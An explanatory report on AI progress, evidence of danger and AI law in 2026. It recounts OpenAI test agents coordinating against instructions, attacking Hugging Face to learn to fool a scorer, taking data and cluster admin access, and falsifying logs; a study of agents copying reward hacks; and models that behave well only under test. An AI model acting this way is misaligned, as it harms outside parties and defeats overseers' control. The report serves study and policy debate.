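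Mowshowitz judges Anthropic's pace to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That follows if overall progress has doubled, because methods must then be improving up to three times as fast as normal, a multiplier the scenario reaches in January 2027. If overall progress has sped up only 1.4 times, METR's lower figure, and methods contribute half of normal progress, the multiplier is about 1.8. That would put Anthropic behind schedule, a little past the scenario's early 2026 stage. In the most important period, which is still to come, *AI 2027* has its multiplier rise from 4 to 50 within six months, and nothing measured so far resembles that.

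### Tests on real work

The doubled pace METR reported applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers. This is easy in programming and mathematics but hard in work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America.

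Epoch tried something similar with its own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

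These failures are evidence against the idea that AI can already run research alone, but weaker evidence against fast progress towards it. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November test, 17 points more than its predecessor had a month earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it on Epoch's index but averaged only 65%, so two models with similar benchmark results can differ considerably in practice. A model that falls short of a good employee may still do much of the employee's work if someone chooses the question and corrects the mistakes.

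Randomised trials are the best way to measure how much AI speeds people up. METR's most recent trial with programmers, reported in February 2026, suggested a modest gain. Programmers from its earlier experiment took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI.

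In the earlier experiment, AI had slowed programmers by 19%, though they thought it had made them 20% faster. But when Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues pooled three trials of an older AI assistant, involving 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, they found that it raised the number of completed tasks by 26%.

All these trials predate the models of autumn 2026, so they cannot rule out a tenfold speed-up at Anthropic now. But they are a strong reason not to accept that figure just because people there feel faster. Even a real speed-up at Anthropic would be weak evidence about other workplaces, where AI spreads more slowly.

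### Signs to look for by the end of 2027

If the record score on Epoch's index keeps rising at its old rate, it should be about 188 in November 2027, 14 points above Fable 5.2. If the rate of progress has doubled across the industry, it should be about 202. Fable 5.2 and the new record holder would have to be scored on the same version of the index, since refitting can move a score by several points. A record near 188 would be hard to reconcile with an industry-wide doubling, unless companies had much better models they hadn't released.

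A second METR assessment of Anthropic would help more. The equation predicts that if AI is speeding up its own development, the speed-up should be well above two by next autumn. If it is still about two despite much better models, harder ideas or scarce chips are offsetting the gains. The same measurement at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether Anthropic was only catching up. It would be especially useful to know how much computing power each company gave to experiments, because continued acceleration with hardly any more of it would seriously weaken the objection about chips.

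To show judgement, AI would have to design a test that METR's staff find good enough to use, and write a research plan that Epoch's staff accept as they would a colleague's. Either could happen within months, given how much models improved between Epoch's last two rounds. If neither has happened by the end of 2027, automated research will still be limited to tasks that computers can grade, and the dates in *AI 2027* will have passed.

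In its next trial, METR could randomly assign programmers to the newest model or to one a year older, so nobody would have to work without AI. If AI's help is growing as fast as Anthropic's staff believe, those with the newer model should finish their tasks far sooner.

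## What tests and incidents have shown about the danger

Fast progress is alarming only if more capable models can also do more harm. Since July 2026 there has been a real case of an AI company losing control of a model in testing. Before then, critics could call the worst of that harm hypothetical, and Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes how often people dismissed predictions of such an event. Researchers have also tested how agents learn to cheat and whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory.

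### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began a new round of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent tries to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

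Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. One stuck agent left a request for help where others could find it, and within hours more than 50 were exchanging messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI called the figure accurate.

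The agents' written reasoning shows that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had got their answers. Early accounts said that they wanted to steal the answers, but they had worked out how to produce them within hours of finding one another. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

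One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the group information. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face had nothing to do with their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated over harming a real company, then went ahead after another posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

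The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data and passwords for internal systems. Some copied private test material into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected. Amodei takes the incident very seriously but accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

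OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

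OpenAI paused some training, deactivated the research model, and made these monitors compulsory for tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This defence may weaken with time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

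### What outsiders could and could not examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them the messages, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and time with nine researchers. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

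The investigators could not run the research model. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That last question matters most for judging the size of the danger. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with companies and that this affected some drafting decisions.

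The transcripts were so long that the three investigators had AI agents read most of them, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as some of the attacking agents had. They made errors that the investigators took some time to spot, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch them lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, apparently as small trials. Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated the events too, so the main events are well established, but the attacking agents' motives are less certain.

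### A rehearsal or a contained failure

Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he treats the incident as a rehearsal for that. Cotra, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

Others blamed a badly built test. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, argues that such systems are designed to get round restrictions and break into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". In *AIPolitics 25*, Saunders quotes Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, as calling the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". OpenAI's own results give this view some support. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public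 ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure around them could fall more than a hundredfold.

Newport is right about the sloppiness. But the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program, and many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Poor containment explains how they reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds carried on after noting that they shouldn't. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring than it sounds when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, because a single request for help was enough to start the message board. Companies will also keep testing models without the usual protections, since they need to know what the models can do.

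Anthropic and Meta also reported similar incidents that summer, though Amodei describes the incidents outside OpenAI as less severe. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complicated systems can be expected to produce. Such accidents tend to recur, although the term sounds calmer than "warning shot".

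### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

If one agent's bad idea can spread to hundreds, tests of single agents will miss part of the danger. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a fault in the scoring. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass, which its instructions forbade.

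Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label that said whether the system had accepted it. The results below come from several experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
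| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they treat acceptance as permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid found signs of both. Agents copied identical code much more often when it was labelled as accepted, which points to permission, but many also copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. Even without an example to copy, a third of team agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

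Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%, though part of that gap may be because some problems are easier to cheat on. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

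Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the system had accepted. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where agents dropped their doubts once others seemed to approve.

The results depend heavily on the model, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which is evidence that developers can prevent the behaviour. However, Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The experiments show how easily a minor violation can spread, but agents that will fake a test result might still refuse to attack a hospital.

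### Attacks on software

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write a program that exploits it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, which followed in June, scored only modestly higher than the Preview on tests such as writing exploits.

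Once a repair is published, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was, and a model that writes exploits quickly leaves website owners less time to install the repair. In October 2026 many people feared this was about to happen. On 21 October, PHP's developers issued emergency repairs for two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

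By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). This is mildly encouraging, because AI helped defenders find serious flaws in time to repair them. But five days is a short time, and a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months. The harder test will come when anyone can download a model as good as Mythos. That could happen around the turn of the year, counting Epoch AI's gap of six or seven months from Anthropic's public release in June.

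### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from an experiment in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

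Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. This surprised specialists, because one of the models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. Models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners could not tell that they were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

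With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before they failed. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 made beginners several times more likely to succeed, but they may still have made a smaller difference.

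The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's senior authors, notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. People also get better at using AI, and 40% of the participants who had it never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong. The trial tested only beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts matters more and will come first, because experts can ask better questions and recognise bad advice.

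AI already helps beginners a great deal with computer-based tasks. A 2026 study found that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as people with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Hands-on skill is still a real obstacle, so high scores on written tests exaggerate the danger from beginners. How long it remains an obstacle depends partly on how much laboratory work machines take over.

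### What companies say about newer models

Anthropic uses two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher level if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached only the lower level, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It judged Mythos 5.1 the same way, "with some uncertainty", and in November decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher level either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in advance.

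Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched its public model with almost all biology questions blocked, because a dangerous request can look like ordinary research. This precaution shows that Anthropic was seriously worried, but it doesn't show that the model could help someone make a working weapon.

Other developers have published even less evidence from laboratories. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how much the company's new model and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped beginners write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The study was too small to give a statistically significant result, and nobody tried the plans. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Its choice of comparison has a drawback, because if every developer checks only whether its model is more dangerous than one already available,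 the danger can rise in small steps that each look acceptable.

### Evidence that would change minds

The July 2026 incident showed that agents can work together for days against their instructions without their developer noticing. But one case can't establish how much damage a later group could do, because that depends on how capable the group is and how quickly people stop it.

OpenAI now has a way to measure how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. Outside evaluators could help resolve the disagreement by running the same measurement on each new model, in a properly sealed environment and without the usual protections. If the rate fell as models became more capable, people who see a rehearsal should become less worried. If it held steady or rose, a badly built test would no longer be an adequate explanation. Those who see a contained failure should also change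 their minds if agents did something similar while the monitors and protections were running.

The danger of cyberattacks will become clearer in the months after Mythos-class models become downloadable. If attackers exploit new flaws on a large scale before most system owners can install fixes, Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence in defenders will look misplaced. If successful attacks hardly increase, fears based on the April jump were probably too strong.

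Researchers need to run a new biology trial with current models, and preferably another with trained scientists. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. If 6.6% of people again succeeded without AI, a trial with about 85 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Detecting a doubling of the success rate would take roughly 300 in each group, four times as many as in the 2025 trial, so a second null result from a small trial should not be taken as reassurance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain.

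## Whether law and oversight can keep up

By the time Hong and colleagues published their biology trial, newer models had overtaken the ones they tested. Legislators who wait for such evidence will write rules for outdated models, but they may write the wrong rules if they act without it. The dates of the main AI laws offer a rough check on premise 3 of the argument for urgency, that law is falling behind.

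### Two dilemmas

David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects on society. By the time they can see the effects, firms have invested in it and customers depend on it, so change is expensive and many people resist it. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, partly because developers revise models so quickly and partly because nobody can see clearly how the models work.

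In the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, the danger of waiting is that harm could occur in the meantime, even if the technology were still easy to change.

Experience is more encouraging than either dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that rich democracies have often let a harm grow and then brought it under control. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 and, after the government tightened its limits, 13,200 in 2010. But the article counts such late control as a success only where the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer permanent damage in the meantime.

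Regulators have also done well with nuclear power and airliners, which can fail catastrophically. Only a limited number of skilled organisations run these systems, so engineers can build in several layers of protection and inspectors can check them. Training a frontier model is similar in that few companies can do it, but the similarity ends once anyone can download the weights.

The same article lists risks from scientific research among those that societies have handled well. In 1974 molecular biologists stopped certain gene-splicing experiments, and in 1975 they agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California. A year later the US National Institutes of Health made precautions a condition of its grants. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so no public funder can impose conditions on them in this way.

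### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, and its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules later. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley. Developers of the most advanced models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not force them to comply or fine them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

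Other parts of the Act have been delayed. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which adds that legislators wanted technical standards to be ready first. The last rules to apply will therefore be the ones the Commission drafted first. The amendment took only about eight months to go from proposal to law, so the EU can legislate quickly, at least to postpone existing rules.

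California's governor vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, exactly a year later. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the United States. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law.

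The table shows how long each law took and how many points frontier models would gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index in that time, at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

| Law | Proposed | Duties apply | Time taken | Gain at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | 60 points |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 26 points |
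| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 14 points |

The last column is only an illustration, because progress was slower for much of the EU's 51 months and the index does not measure danger. Still, 60 points is three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A law does not have to go out of date with each new model, because a duty to assess risks applies to later models too. Delay does the most damage when a new danger requires a duty that no existing law imposes.

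### What the law requires

California's law and the EU's already apply to frontier companies. New York's will apply from 1 January 2027, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that an Illinois law also starts that year.

| | California | New York, from January | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, and register with the state | Assess and reduce severe risks |
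| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at that rate. The New York legislature originally voted for fines of $10 million and $30 million, and for a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andrews reports that the final text was weaker after pressure from the technology industry.

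Both state laws let each company decide what its framework says. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it. A company that changes its framework has to publish its reasons. Breaking a strict promise would get a company in more trouble than never making one, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

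Audits are the weakest part of this oversight. California's legislators dropped compulsory outside audits from SB 53 before passing it, so a company must describe how it uses outside assessors but can decide how much they do. The EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting the AI Act's requirements does call for independent outside evaluation in most cases. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta did not, and Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security.

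Whether a company must report an incident depends on how the law defines one, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. New York counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and the break-in injured nobody. California might have required a report on other grounds, because its law also covers models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI didn't learn what its agents had done until four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

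Both states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The exemption protects company secrets and avoids revealing security holes to attackers, but researchers outside government may never learn of near misses, the data most needed to estimate the hazard rate.

### Promises in Washington

The main federal measure is a promise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It asks for four layers of control:

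1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

Banks arrange their risk controls similarly, but a bank also has a government supervisor who can punish it. The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could follow all four layers and still advance as fast as it liked. Basu notes that the accord's vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for tougher rules.

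Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*), and none followed in the next month. Some federal politicians have put more effort into stopping state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later (PYMNTS, 2026, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and the FRONTIER Act now before it would do so.

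The state legislators behind these laws doubt that the laws are enough. On 3 September 2026 the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) says that AI is likely to advance faster than governments are acting, and that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators seldom admit that laws they have just passed are inadequate, so the statement is good evidence for premise 3. However, the framework could expose the companies to antitrust suits, and the sponsors had no power to protect them from federal ones.

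China has shown that a government can move faster. Its regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put them into effect that August, though the rules cover only services offered to the public. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). If those standards cover training and internal testing, they would apply at the stage when OpenAI's agents escaped.

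### What regulators can see

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of any Western regulator. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how they escalate. The office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include source code. Finally, it can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company may avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

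The office has few people to do this. Soares reports that it employed 145 people in July, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. In November, Anthropic alone moved more than 100 people into alignment, security and monitoring, more than the office's compliance and safety teams combined. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

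New York's new AI office appointed its first full-time employee only in September, 張 reports, although a research centre at Binghamton University is to help it review the companies' frameworks and should eventually draw on more than 80 researchers from across the state. The state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

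The summer's break-ins are the first real test of the EU's powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman warned in September that the EU could recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the office found them insufficient and demanded more, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

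In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. If Bloomberg is right, at least five months will have passed between OpenAI's break-in and the start of a formal case. That is quick for a competition or privacy case, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models in the meantime.

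The Act's exemption for research is a bigger obstacle. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and lawyers told Euronews that the exemption puts testing of such models beyond the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the worst incident so far took place during testing, before the EU's strongest powers apply.

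California's SB 53 comes closer to covering that stage. It requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. But the companies write the summaries, and the state has no evaluators inside the companies to check them. Even when METR had people inside Anthropic, the company removed more than half of the most informative evidence from what METR published.

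### The case that the gap is smaller than it looks

Some critics of new AI laws think that people who see a legal gap overlook the laws that already apply. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that Anthropic had warned the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

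This old power also strengthens the new transparency laws. A company that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers, and the commission could act on that without a new statute. But for a first deception, it can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company later disobeys.

Governments can also act quickly after a shock. American senators had argued over drug safety for years before doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to birth defects in November 1961. Congress then passed a much stricter drug law within a year. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models without needing a new law. On this view, a legislature's slowness in quiet times is weak evidence of how it would act in an emergency.

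A third argument is that passing laws quickly can itself do harm. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, points to proposals in Utah and Washington State that would make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Nobody knows whether this helps, and people may learn to ignore the reminders. Frazier complains that many state AI laws neither require anyone to collect evidence on whether they work nor include a sunset clause, which would end them on a set date unless legislators renewed them.

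Computing thresholds fail less noticeably. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Like a fixed limit on chips, this threshold will miss equally capable models once companies can train them with less computing power. It will still cover the most advanced models, because companies keep using more computing power to train them, so the gap matters mainly for cheap imitations. The European Commission can update its threshold without a new law, while in California a state department can only recommend a change to the legislature.

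AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Amodei says Anthropic held a similar position in 2023 and 2024, when it feared that early rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the most important dangers.

People who want faster action can accept most of this and still object that lawsuits, investigations and emergency laws all come after the harm. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children, and the law that followed came too late for them. It protected later patients because medicine and government were still working. An AI system that nobody could shut down might leave no chance to protect people afterward.

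The claim about shocks has also had a first test in the Hugging Face break-in. Five months later, the companies had signed an accord and federal officials had opened inquiries, but Congress had passed nothing. The break-in hurt nobody, so this is weak evidence of how Congress would respond to a real catastrophe. But it suggests that an incident may have to do great harm before legislators treat it as an emergency.

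### Rules that wait for evidence

Because legislation is slow, legislators could pass rules now that impose a duty only if a model reaches a specified result on a specified test. For example, a law could bar a company from releasing a model's weights for public download if a controlled trial showed that the model raised beginners' success at laboratory work by 15 percentage points. The ban would then apply without waiting for Congress to act. If no model ever reached that threshold, the rule would cost little more than the trials.

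Bengio and his co-authors proposed rules of this kind in *Science* in 2024, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes something close to them. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. But he would leave stricter measures until AI looks less like aircraft and "more like weaponizable nuclear materials". He also worries that current policy is "at least a year out of step", which is a reason to write the stricter measures before they are needed.

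Much depends on how accurate the tests are. In a hypothetical example, a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. Given 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, it would flag 28, 19 of them wrongly, and miss one dangerous model. Much of the disagreement about triggers arises because companies worry about being unable to sell harmless products, while people who fear extinction worry about the dangerous model that passes.

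Supporters of a halt add that a model that passes safety tests might be the most dangerous, because models increasingly recognise tests and could behave well only during them. OpenAI's agents also did their damage during a test, so a rule that blocks unsafe releases would have come too late. Legislators could address the second problem by requiring developers to keep a model in a sealed environment once it reaches a certain level of hacking skill. They have no comparable solution for a model that hides what it can do.

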